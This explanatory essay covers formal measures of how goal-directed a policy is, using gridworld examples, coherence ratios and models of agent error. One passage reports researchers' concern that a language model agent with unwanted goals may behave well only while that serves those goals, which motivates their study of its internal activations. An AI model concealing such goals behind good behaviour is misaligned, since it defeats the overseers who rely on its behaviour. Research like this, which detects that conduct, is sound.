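# Measuring how goal-directed a policy is in gridworlds and other small environments

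## Policies, rewards and when a goal explains behaviour

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system acts to bring about some outcome. People judge it quickly and mostly without thinking, as when they see a goal in a cat crossing a lawn towards a bird but not in a leaf blown along the same path. Over the past decade, AI researchers have tried to calculate it, partly for safety reasons, because many of the feared harms from advanced AI involve a system pursuing a goal nobody wanted it to have.

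Measures of goal-directedness use different calculations. Some compare how well a goal and a mechanical rule predict the same behaviour. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) compares goal-based predictions with chance. Sampling-based coherence compares the probability of getting a pattern of behaviour by optimising for a randomly drawn goal with the probability of drawing that pattern directly at random. Causal tests change the effects of a system's actions and check whether its behaviour adapts. Researchers have mostly tried these measures on environments small enough to solve exactly. The measures share a vocabulary and one philosophical idea.

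### A mouse on nine squares

A gridworld is a board of squares on which something moves one step at a time. For example, a board might have three rows of three squares, with a mouse in the bottom left corner and a piece of cheese in the top right. At each step the mouse can go up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Pick one of the four directions at random" is a policy, and so is "go up until you hit the wall, then go right". Running a policy from a starting square produces a trajectory, the record of squares visited and moves made. An observer usually sees a few trajectories and has to guess the policy that produced them.

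Researchers usually describe such a world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It lists the states (here the nine squares), the actions (the four moves), the transition probabilities (where each move leads) and the rewards (say 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the run, and 0 for everything else). The next state may depend only on the current state and action. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), treat this as a requirement that the state include whatever part of the past still matters. If the cheese may be placed in either of two corners, for example, the state has to include the cheese's position as well as the mouse's. They also propose the "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected total of a single number. Most measures of goal-directedness represent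 goals in this way.

If the cheese is worth 1 no matter when the mouse reaches it, a mouse that wanders for a hundred steps first scores as well as one that runs straight there. One remedy is a horizon, a fixed number of steps after which the run stops. Another is a discount factor, which shrinks the reward for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, cheese reached on the first move is worth 1, on the second 0.9, and on the fourth 0.9³, or 0.729.

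The value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the mouse can expect if it takes that action and then follows some given policy. An optimal policy takes an action of the highest value in every state. The best total the mouse can expect from each square is:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.9 | 1 | cheese |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0.729 (start) | 0.81 | 0.9 |

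In the starting corner, going up and going right are both worth 0.729, while bumping into a wall wastes a step and is worth 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656. An optimal mouse may therefore go either up or right. A mouse that picks directions at random can expect only about 0.204 from the same corner, because it takes so long to find the cheese. These figures come from the Bellman equations, one for each square, which set a square's value equal to the expected immediate reward plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next square.

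### Likelihood, Bayes' rule and interventions

Suppose the mouse goes up, right, up, right and reaches the cheese. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of these moves if the hypothesis is true. If the mouse is heading for the cheese, takes only shortest routes and tosses a coin whenever two moves are equally good, it tosses a coin for the first three moves and the last is forced, so the likelihood is 1/8. If the mouse picks each move at random from the four directions, the likelihood is (1/4)⁴, or 1/256.

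The likelihood of a long run is very small, so people usually add up the natural logarithms of the move probabilities. The unit is then the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss has a log probability of about −0.69 nats. The cheese hypothesis scores −2.08 nats on this run and the random hypothesis −5.55, a gap of 3.47. Scores can also be averaged over moves. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that chooses once between left and right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. A forecaster who gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8 averages −0.50 nats a move, while one who always gives each side 0.5 averages −0.69.

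Under Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies their prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods, which is 32 to 1 here. An observer who began at even odds should now be 97% sure that the mouse is after the cheese rather than wandering. One who began by giving this a 1 in 100 chance should be only about 24% sure.

Both observers have assumed that these are the only two candidates. Under a third, the rule "alternate up and right, whatever happens", the run had a probability of 1, eight times higher than under the cheese hypothesis. But before seeing the run, an observer would probably have had no reason to favour this rule over the other eleven that alternate two different directions. Spreading belief equally over all twelve lowers the likelihood to 1/12, slightly below the cheese hypothesis's 1/8. The support that a goal gets from behaviour therefore depends on its rivals and on how much belief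 the observer gave each of them in advance.

An intervention sets a variable by hand instead of just observing it, and is usually written do(X = x). Take the 80% mouse again, with the cheese equally likely to be on the left or right. If you see the mouse go left, the chance that it gets the cheese is 0.8, because its choice is evidence of where the cheese is. If you pick it up and put it on the left, written do(move = left), the chance is 0.5. The intervention cuts the link from the cheese's position to the mouse's move and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. An experimenter can also change what a move does, for example by rigging the floor so that "left" carries the mouse right. If the mouse has time to relearn, switches its moves and still reaches the cheese, that is evidence that its behaviour depended on its consequences.

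### Dennett's stances

The philosophical idea comes from Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which asks how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. From the physical stance, you trace the machine's electrical state through the laws of nature. From the design stance, you follow the program and assume that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, you assume that the machine has certain goals and information, and work out the most rational move. The best chess programs were already too complicated for the first two methods to be practical, so the intentional stance was an opponent's best hope of predicting their moves. We do the same with animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict where it will go without knowing anything about its nerves.

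Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and argued that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. One objection is that everything would then qualify, even a lectern, whose behaviour fits a belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there. Dennett replied that attributing these to the lectern gives us no new predictions, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

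The same point holds for likelihoods. If an object can do only one thing, every hypothesis gives that thing a probability of 1, so the gap between any two hypotheses is 0 nats. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a "cheese-craving stone", which cannot move, so its random and optimal behaviour are the same. The lectern's problem is worse for objects that do move, because any policy is optimal under some reward function. A measure must therefore limit the goals it may use.

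The result depends on both the system and the observer's choices. Dennett held that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure, once adopted, is perfectly objective. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, only a fit between a formal model and the system it models. The two positions are closer than they sound. Anyone who uses the same candidate goals, rivals and starting odds will calculate the same 3.47 nats as above, but the observer has to choose those inputs, because nothing about the mouse determines them.

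In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use three of Dennett's examples as informal test cases. They drop the design stance and ask only whether a system is easier to describe as a "device", which maps inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", which optimises something.

A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain the curve of its path and a goal of reaching the ground does not.

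A thermostat is a borderline case for explanation by goals, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same thing. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett argues that animals are different. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and the goal captures what these have in common, which no physiological description is likely to do. A simple thermostat has only one reading and one switch, so there is hardly anything for a goal to unify.

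A program that plays a game well is an agent. Orseau and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's policy network, part of the go program built by DeepMind. A mechanical description of the network is a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short. The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead, so anyone who thinks that having a goal requires working out consequences will deny that it is an agent, and many people have that intuition. Still, a measure built on Dennett's idea should give the stone a low score, the thermostat a middling one and the go player a high one. If it does not, its defenders need to explain why.

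### Four questions that are easy to run together

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to identify which goal a system has by inferring a reward function from its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues point out that this does not show whether the system is an agent. Behaviour also does not always identify a single goal. On the nine squares, "get the cheese" and "get to the top right corner" predict the same moves until someone moves the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

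Most of the measures address how strongly the behaviour points to any goal at all, which MacDermott and colleagues separate from the question IRL addresses. The answer is an amount of evidence, so it depends on how much behaviour was observed. A single step up from the starting corner favours the cheese hypothesis over random movement by only 2 to 1, however strongly the mouse pursues the cheese.

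*How capable is the system?* A mouse that keeps missing the cheese may not care for it, or may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to take capability out of the score by dividing what a system achieves by what it could have achieved, both counted from a random baseline:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return given its capabilities − random return)

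Suppose two mice both earn 0.5 on average from the starting corner, where random movement earns 0.204. One has a poor sense of smell and could not have done better, so it scores 1. The other could have earned the full 0.729, so it scores 0.296/0.525, or about 0.56. If the two make identical moves, no measure computed from the policy alone can distinguish them, so capability has to be measured separately. Everitt and colleagues measured it with subtasks in a block-stacking environment. Most of the eight language models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements of the blocks before building.

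Two systems can have the same policy even if one plans ahead and the other looks up its moves in a table. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise the further safety concern that a system with unwanted goals may behave well for as long as that serves those goals. They therefore studied internal activations as well as behaviour. They could decode a rough map of the agent's position in a grid and its target's position from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI.

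In one of their behavioural experiments, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still reached its target in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. This could be a lapse in competence, a weak second goal of collecting keys, or a habit from training with no goal behind it. We can't tell which from the move counts alone.

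### Why the environments are small

Most of these measures require knowing what a system pursuing a given goal would do, and in a small grid a computer can calculate that exactly. The nine-square world, for example, has only eight unknown values. Arghal and colleagues give further reasons for using grids that are fully visible to the system. The system then doesn't have to remember, explore or guess what is hidden, and failures at any of these could be mistaken for a lack of goal-directedness. The researchers had found that language models, including the leading ones, did badly in partly visible grids and often retraced their steps.

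In small grids, it also tends to be obvious whether a policy is goal-directed. If a mouse that runs straight to the cheese gets a low score for goal-directedness, most people will conclude that the score is wrong. In a large system, nobody has an independent judgment like this to check the score against.

The same simplicity makes it harder to say which goal a system has. Dennett observed that a thermostat's mechanism, connected differently, could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little sense in which its states are about heat. If the thermostat also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer other interpretations would fit. A mouse on a nine-square grid is much closer to the plain thermostat.

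## Rewards that make any policy look optimal, and how to exclude them

Suppose the mouse ignores the cheese and walks in circles. It is easy to invent a reward function under which this is the best it can do. Pay the mouse 1 for each move that its policy π prescribes in the current state s, and nothing for any other move:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), otherwise 0

With a discount factor of 0.9, the circling mouse's total reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. No policy can do better, because no step gives a reward above 1. The argument doesn't depend on the mouse or the board, so it works for any deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state) in any MDP that runs forever. If runs can end, the mouse might get more reward by departing from its policy to prolong the run. Giving a reward of 0 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it avoids this problem.

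This reward is designed to make one particular policy optimal, whereas a constant reward of zero makes every policy optimal because they all earn the same total.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell dealt with this problem when they set out inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They worked out the complete set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. When rewards depend only on the state, π is optimal exactly when, in every state s and for every action a,

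expected V(next state) after π(s) ≥ expected V(next state) after a

Here V is a state's value when the mouse follows π. The current state's own reward drops out, because the mouse collects it whatever it does next. If the reward is the same everywhere, both sides are equal and every policy passes. So some reward always fits, and an observer who finds one has learned nothing yet. (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved a stronger result for systems that may also make mistakes.)

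### Coherence without goals

The same construction came up in a debate about advanced AI. Coherence arguments hold that anyone who does not maximise expected utility is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Some people concluded from this that very capable AI systems would be goal-directed. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point: whatever a system has done, it could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above all others. For example, a mouse that gives up one crumb to get from A to B and another to get back isn't wasting crumbs if it likes the walk enough.

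*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that he misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes systems toward goal-directed behavior. A training process that scores an AI on later outcomes will also tend to remove a habit of running in circles.

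These replies are about which AI systems are likely to exist, and they may well be right. But a measure that starts from a policy and accepts any reward as an explanation can still make any policy look optimal. If such systems pursue outcomes, the measure has to reflect that by allowing only rewards that depend on outcomes.

### Ways to restrict the rewards

The simplest restriction is to let the reward depend only on where the mouse is, not on how it moves. This rules out the made-to-measure reward. A stricter version from John Wentworth came up in the comments on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, a 2024 forum post by Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto. He allows no payoff along the way, so a state is worth only what it can lead to much later. Suppose a mouse moves from A to B when it could have stayed at A, and from B to A when it could have stayed at B. The first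 move requires B to be worth more than A, and the second requires the opposite, so no set of values fits. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) similarly assigns values only to the state at a final time.

A reply to Wentworth's comment extended the idea to worlds with several exits where the agent gets reward only for leaving. An observer can check whether the policy takes the shortest path to the exit it chooses, whether it trades extra steps for a better exit at a consistent rate, and whether all the exits can be ranked from these trades.

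This restriction still allows constant rewards, because equal values at A and B fit any policy. It therefore needs a separate rule against indifference, as do causal definitions of agents. It also excludes real goals, such as that of someone who jogs round the park for the sake of the jog and ends up where they started. The restriction is also easy to avoid, because an MDP's state may include a record of the last move, and a reward for states can then depend on moves again.

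An observer can instead write a short list of goals, such as "reach this square" for each of the nine squares. This excludes both trivial rewards. But a mouse that is avoiding a cat will get a low score because its goal isn't on the list. The observer may also be tempted to write the list after watching the mouse.

Instead of limiting rewards to a list, one can penalise complex rewards. Ng and Russell penalised rewards in proportion to their total size across states, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. Such a penalty does not exclude the constant reward of zero, which is the simplest possible reward, so they combined it with a preference for rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

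Vanessa Kosoy's definition, from her 2023 research agenda, deals with both trivial rewards in one subtraction. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write it as

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π on the utility function U. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. M is a universal computer that fixes the prior over environments, so it plays the part of the system's beliefs. To get the score, find the shortest program that does as well as π at U, subtract the bits needed to state U and M, and take the largest difference that any U and M can give.

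Only π earns the maximum under the made-to-measure reward, and stating that reward takes about as many bits as stating π, so the difference is about zero. With a constant reward, the shortest possible program does as well as π, so the difference is again about zero. Xu and Rivera note that random policies score close to zero. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over all computable environments, scores infinity.

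A policy that pursues its goal in a simple way scores low under this definition. A nine-square board with four moves to choose from in each of eight squares has only 4⁸ = 65,536 deterministic policies. Anyone who knows the board can specify one of them in 16 bits, which leaves little room for any mouse to score well. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A program that searches every possible game of go is short and plays perfectly, although it would never finish on a real computer. AlphaGo's policy network therefore scores low for the goal of winning, even though it was one of the clear cases of an agent. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because it involves a search over all utility functions and universal computers.

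Finally, a measure can give credit for a goal only if few policies achieve it. On nine squares, 16 of the 65,536 policies are optimal for the cheese, because up and right are equally good on four squares and only one move is best on the other four. All 65,536 are optimal for a constant reward. *Focus* (adamShimi, 2020) proposes a correction of this kind. He wanted a bad go player to count as trying to win, so he measures how close a policy is to any policy that reinforcement learning could produce for a goal, including poorly trained ones. He defines a goal as a set of states and proposes giving larger sets less weight, since every policy achieves the goal "be in any state". One commenter pointed out that without some such weighting, a system that only fetches bananas is also fully focused on "fetch bananas or beat me at chess".

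On its own, this restriction does not exclude a reward made to fit the policy, because exactly one policy is optimal for that reward, which makes it as demanding as a goal can be. The restriction also undervalues easy goals. A mouse that only wants to stay off one dangerous square has a goal, even if most policies would keep it off that square anyway.

### The coherence ratio

Instead of looking for one reward that fits a policy, Xu, Ngo and Soto draw rewards at random and ask how often the policy turns out to be optimal. Under uniform reward sampling (URS), they give every transition an independent random reward between −1 and 1 and then pick a policy that is optimal for those rewards. Under uniform policy sampling (UPS), they pick an action at random in each state. The coherence ratio of a policy π₀ is

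C(π₀) = P(π₀ | URS) / P(π₀ | UPS)

Each policy has the same probability under UPS, so the ratio is P(π₀ | URS) times the number of policies. Its average over all policies is 1. A policy scores above 1 if optimising for a random reward produces it more often than UPS does. Constant rewards, which make every policy optimal, no longer affect the score because the probability of drawing one is zero.

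In a world with two states, A and B, the mouse can stay in its current state or move to the other. This gives four policies, each with probability 1/4 under UPS. If the two states get random rewards, the optimal policy is to go to A and stay there half the time, when A has the higher reward, and to go to B and stay there the other half. Each of these two policies therefore has probability 1/2 under URS and a ratio of 2. "Always stay" and "always move" are optimal only if A and B have exactly the same reward, which has probability zero, so both have a ratio of 0.

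Now put a random reward on each of the four transitions instead. "Always stay" is optimal if staying pays about equally well in both states and better than moving. "Always move" is optimal if the round trip pays more per step than staying in either state. Both can happen, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the ratios are:

| Policy | Random rewards on states | Random rewards on transitions | One positive reward on a random transition |
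|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay | 2 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Go to B and stay | 2 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Always move | 0 | 1.17 | 2 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

The last column is an extreme case of simple rewards, where only one transition is rewarded. If that transition is crossing from A to B, the mouse has to keep going back to cross again, and the same holds for crossing from B to A. "Always move" is therefore optimal for two of the four possible rewards, "go to A and stay" for one, and "always stay" for none. So the same policy can come joint last or first, depending on where the rewards go and how many there are. The discount factor also matters. If it is 0 and the rewards are on transitions, either action is equally likely to be best in each state, independently of the other state, and all four policies have a ratio of 1.

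Xu, Ngo and Soto include a milder preference for simplicity, called uniform sparsity sampling (USS). In a world with N transitions, they draw a number k between 1 and N, give random rewards to k randomly chosen transitions and leave the rest at zero. On average, about half the transitions carry a reward. USS can replace URS in the ratio, or P(π₀ | USS) can be divided by P(π₀ | URS) to measure how simple a policy's rewards are, given that it is optimal for some reward. The researchers also suggest sampling nearly optimal policies, since no real system is exactly optimal for a complicated reward.

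### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Ten states and four actions already give 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million. Most of them would never turn up in a manageable number of draws, so Xu, Ngo and Soto estimate the ratio in reverse. Toss a coin, and draw a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a policy π₀ came from URS is

P(URS | π₀) = 0.5 P(π₀ | URS) / [0.5 P(π₀ | URS) + 0.5 P(π₀ | UPS)]

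The halves cancel. Call the result p. Then 1 − p is the same fraction with P(π₀ | UPS) on top, and dividing one by the other gives

C(π₀) = p / (1 − p)

In the two-state world with rewards on states, the policy "go to A and stay" has p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, and dividing 2/3 by 1/3 gives 2, as before. In a larger world, we can train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy and use its probability in place of p.

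The researchers generated 10,000 random worlds with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action had a certain result, and every state had at least one action that left the system where it was, called a self-loop. They solved half of the worlds for a sparse random reward, gave the other half random policies, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart without seeing the rewards. They compared logistic regression with a small neural network, and several descriptions of the policy:

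- the raw list of actions, along with the map of the world
- how many steps the policy takes to enter a loop from each state, and how long the loop is
- how many other states are directly reachable from the states it visits
- whether it takes self-loops

Self-loops were the most predictive feature, followed by the number of reachable states and the distance to a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did no better than logistic regression. Policies with more self-loops were more likely to be random. Policies that kept more states reachable were more likely to be optimal for some reward, which fits earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues on why optimal policies tend to preserve their options. Xu and Rivera present the same experiment in their 2024 paper and interpret it as evidence that the measure tracks properties we expect of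 goal-directed agents.

The two-state table suggests a more mundane explanation. "Always stay" has two self-loops and the lowest score of the four policies when rewards are on transitions, because a mouse that can reach a better place should usually go there. In the ten-state worlds, a random policy takes a self-loop in at least 2.5 states on average, while an optimal policy often needs only one, at a good place to stop. Counting self-loops therefore works well for spotting random policies in these worlds, but a classifier that relies only on this count can't distinguish between policies with the same number of self-loops.

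Two further results limit the ratio's usefulness. The classifiers could not separate policies optimal for sparse rewards from those optimal for dense ones, though Xu, Ngo and Soto found that the two ratios were nearly equal in these worlds anyway. In worlds with less structure, where each action led to a random mix of states, they drew 10,000 reward functions and no optimal policy appeared more than three times. If random rewards produce nearly every policy equally often, every policy has a ratio near 1 and the measure cannot tell them apart.

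### A taxi and a language model

Taxi is a standard test game with 500 states and six actions, in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop them off. Xu and Rivera used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that builds a table of action values, to train 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones. Their classifiers distinguished the two groups with a loss below 0.2 nats, compared with 0.69 for chance.

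To check whether the classifiers had learned anything like coherence, Xu and Rivera then changed 70 to 80 actions in well-trained taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The damaged policies got roughly the same ratings as the intact ones. The ratings also stayed the same when the researchers swapped actions throughout each policy but left the taxi idle wherever it had been idle before. They concluded that the classifiers were probably responding to how often the taxi stayed put. They describe the Taxi results as inconclusive, which seems fair, since a measure of goal-directedness should easily distinguish a working taxi from one driving in circles. An earlier write-up with slightly different sampling, *Measuring Coherence and Goal Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), had reported that the ratings on its test cases matched intuition.

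Their last experiment used Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and computed the loss on every token (a "dense" loss) or on one or ten random tokens per text (a "sparse" loss). A classifier was trained to distinguish dense from sparse training using the models' internal activations. On models fine-tuned on Orca-Math, another set of maths problems, it correctly ranked the one-token models as sparsest, then the ten-token models, then the dense models. Its accuracy exceeded 70% for the dense loss. It also classified a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

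This probably has little to do with goals. Averaged over many texts, the loss on a random token is the same as the loss on all tokens, so the dense and sparse models were learning the same task, but the sparse ones had a noisier signal. In a gridworld, by contrast, a sparse reward changes which policy is best. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifier may be detecting side effects of fine-tuning, and they tested only one type of model. Arghal and colleagues later tested language models more directly by comparing the models' moves in a grid with those of an optimal policy, though this works only because the researchers had set the goal themselves.

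## Modelling agents that make mistakes

Suppose the mouse on the nine-square board goes up, bumps into the left wall, and then takes a shortest route to the cheese. Almost anyone would say it was after the cheese. But if the cheese hypothesis assumes optimal play, it gives this run a probability of zero, because an optimal mouse never wastes a move on a wall. The log probability is minus infinity however good the later moves are, so the hypothesis that the mouse moves at random does better. A score based on likelihoods therefore needs a model of the mistakes agents make.

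### Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann policies

An epsilon-greedy policy errs with a fixed probability ε, whatever the error costs. In the version that Orseau and colleagues use, if k of the n actions available in a state are best, then

π(a | s) = (1 − ε) / k for each best action, and ε / (n − k) for each other action

In the more common version, the agent picks from all n actions at random with probability ε, so it may pick a best action by chance. Orseau and colleagues changed this so that they could use a simple formula to average over every value of ε instead of choosing a single value.

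A Boltzmann policy makes costly errors rarer than cheap ones:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours higher-value actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches optimal play.

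Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9 and −10. The table gives each action's probability under a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 and an epsilon-greedy policy with ε = 0.1. The loss is minus the log probability, in nats.

| Value of action | Boltzmann probability | Cost | Epsilon-greedy probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| −10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 20.3 | 0.05 | 3.0 |

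Random choice has a log loss of 1.1 nats whichever action the agent takes. After one disastrous move, the Boltzmann hypothesis has a log loss 19.2 nats higher than random choice. Each best move narrows the gap by only 0.79 nats, so the Boltzmann hypothesis needs 25 of them to match random choice, while the epsilon-greedy hypothesis needs two.

Fitting β to the behaviour makes this less extreme. Take two mice that each choose the best action 90 times out of 100. The other 10 times, the careless mouse takes the action worth 9 and the reckless one takes the action worth −10. The epsilon-greedy model beats chance by 70 nats for both. A Boltzmann model with the best-fitting β for each mouse beats chance by 77 nats for the careless mouse and only 19 for the reckless one.

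Whether the epsilon-greedy or the Boltzmann model is better depends on where the errors come from. If a faulty floor sometimes moves the mouse in a random direction, the chance of an error doesn't depend on how bad it is, and the epsilon-greedy model is about right. If the mouse misjudges distances, it will mostly choose the wrong route when two routes are nearly equal, as the Boltzmann model predicts. A mouse that runs into a trap one time in ten may be making mistakes, or it may not mind traps, and we can't tell which from how often it happens.

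The value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is also known. In the starting corner of the nine-square board, a good move is worth 0.729 and a bump 0.656. With β = 1, a Boltzmann mouse makes a good move only 52% of the time, barely more than chance. If the cheese is worth 100 instead of 1, it makes a good move 99.9% of the time. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) points out that choices determine only the product of β and the reward scale. MacDermott and colleagues therefore fit β to each policy, so that doubling the rewards just halves β. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) instead puts a prior on β and infers it together with the reward.

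### Where the Boltzmann form comes from

There are several arguments for the exponential formula. One comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the relative odds of choosing A over B should not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose these odds depend only on the difference in value, d, through some increasing function ψ(d). The odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, so

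ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, exp(βd), which gives the Boltzmann policy. The argument needs at least three actions, because with two there is no third comparison to constrain ψ.

Epsilon-greedy policies break Luce's rule. In the example above, the actions worth 9 and −10 are equally likely. Without the action worth 10, the action worth 9 is the best and becomes nine times as likely as the action worth −10. Under the Boltzmann policy, the odds between these two actions are the same with or without the third.

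Economists often start from random utility instead. The agent always picks the option that looks best, but it sees each option's value with some random error. John Yellott showed in 1977 that if the errors are independent and have the same distribution, and there are at least three options, Luce's rule holds only when the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. So the Boltzmann formula describes an agent whose errors follow this distribution.

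Under Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, an observer makes the most random prediction that fits what they know, so that they don't assume anything extra. If they know only the agent's average value, they maximise the entropy −Σ p log p while holding the average Σ p Q fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p = βQ + constant, which is the Boltzmann policy again. The epsilon-greedy policy in the table achieves an average value of 8.95 with an entropy of 0.39 nats. A Boltzmann policy with β of about 0.14 achieves the same average with an entropy of 0.80 nats, so an observer who predicts with it assumes less about how the agent errs.

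Brian Ziebart extended this to sequences of decisions around 2010. His maximum causal entropy method looks for a policy that matches the demonstrator's averages on a list of features, such as how often it crosses grass, and is otherwise as random as possible. "Causal" means that the randomness of each move is measured given only what the agent has seen by then. The result is a Boltzmann policy in which each state has a "soft" value:

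V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

The action values Q are in turn calculated from the soft values of the states that follow. When a state has several actions, its soft value is higher than the value of the best one, and the gap grows with the number of good options. Suppose going left leads to a room with ten exits worth 1 each, and going right leads to a room with a single exit worth 2. With β = 1 and no discounting, the left room has a soft value of 1 + log 10, or 3.3, and the right room 2. A maximum causal entropy agent goes left 79% of the time, while a Boltzmann agent that uses ordinary optimal values does so 27% of the time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that maximum causal entropy policies, unlike Boltzmann policies, may favour a suboptimal action.

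Pitis derives the bonus from assumptions about rational choice and interprets it as the value of being able to choose, but acknowledges that one of these assumptions is strong and that the derivation depends heavily on it. I think the agreement among all these arguments is weaker evidence than it first seems.

 

Jaynes's argument is about what an observer should assume, and the other arguments hold only for agents that meet their conditions. None of them shows that a particular mouse errs in this way.

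### Mistakes that are not random

Luce's rule gives odd results when some actions are near-copies. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing between eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A Boltzmann policy gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability, although there are only two distinct answers. The same happens on the nine-square board if we add a second button for "up". A near-optimal mouse in the starting corner should go up half the time, but the model now predicts two thirds. Orseau and colleagues' epsilon-greedy policy has the same problem, because it splits its probability equally between the best actions. One remedy is the nested logit model, which treats the choice as first between groups of similar actions and then within a group, but someone has to decide which actions are similar.

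Habits are a more serious problem, because both models treat errors as independent. Suppose a mouse faces the choice between actions worth 10, 9 and −10 ten times and takes the action worth 9 every time, because it always turns left there. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, this behaviour favours a rival goal that swaps the values of the first two actions by 10 nats, or about 22,000 to 1, so the observer becomes almost certain of the wrong goal.

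*GRAIL* (2026) tested a milder habit in Minigrid, a family of gridworlds. The agent had several equally short routes to each of two goals but always preferred a particular route to each. Methods that treated all shortest routes as equally likely could fail to tell the goals apart, because the early moves were equally good for both. Models trained on ten demonstrations per goal learned the habit and could tell the goals apart. However, these models need demonstrations with known goals, which nobody has for an unfamiliar system. A model can also predict behaviour well just by copying it, without containing any goal.

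A single β for all states is another simplification, since some choices are harder to judge than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows how this can lead to errors when people compare options in pairs. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority is right in every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, B wins more comparisons than A, and a model with one β ranks B first.

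Giving each pair its own β lets any values that agree with the majority choices fit perfectly. If each pair may also have a built-in leaning towards one option, any values at all fit, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that judgments likely to reflect a bias count for less, which requires independent evidence of where the biases are.

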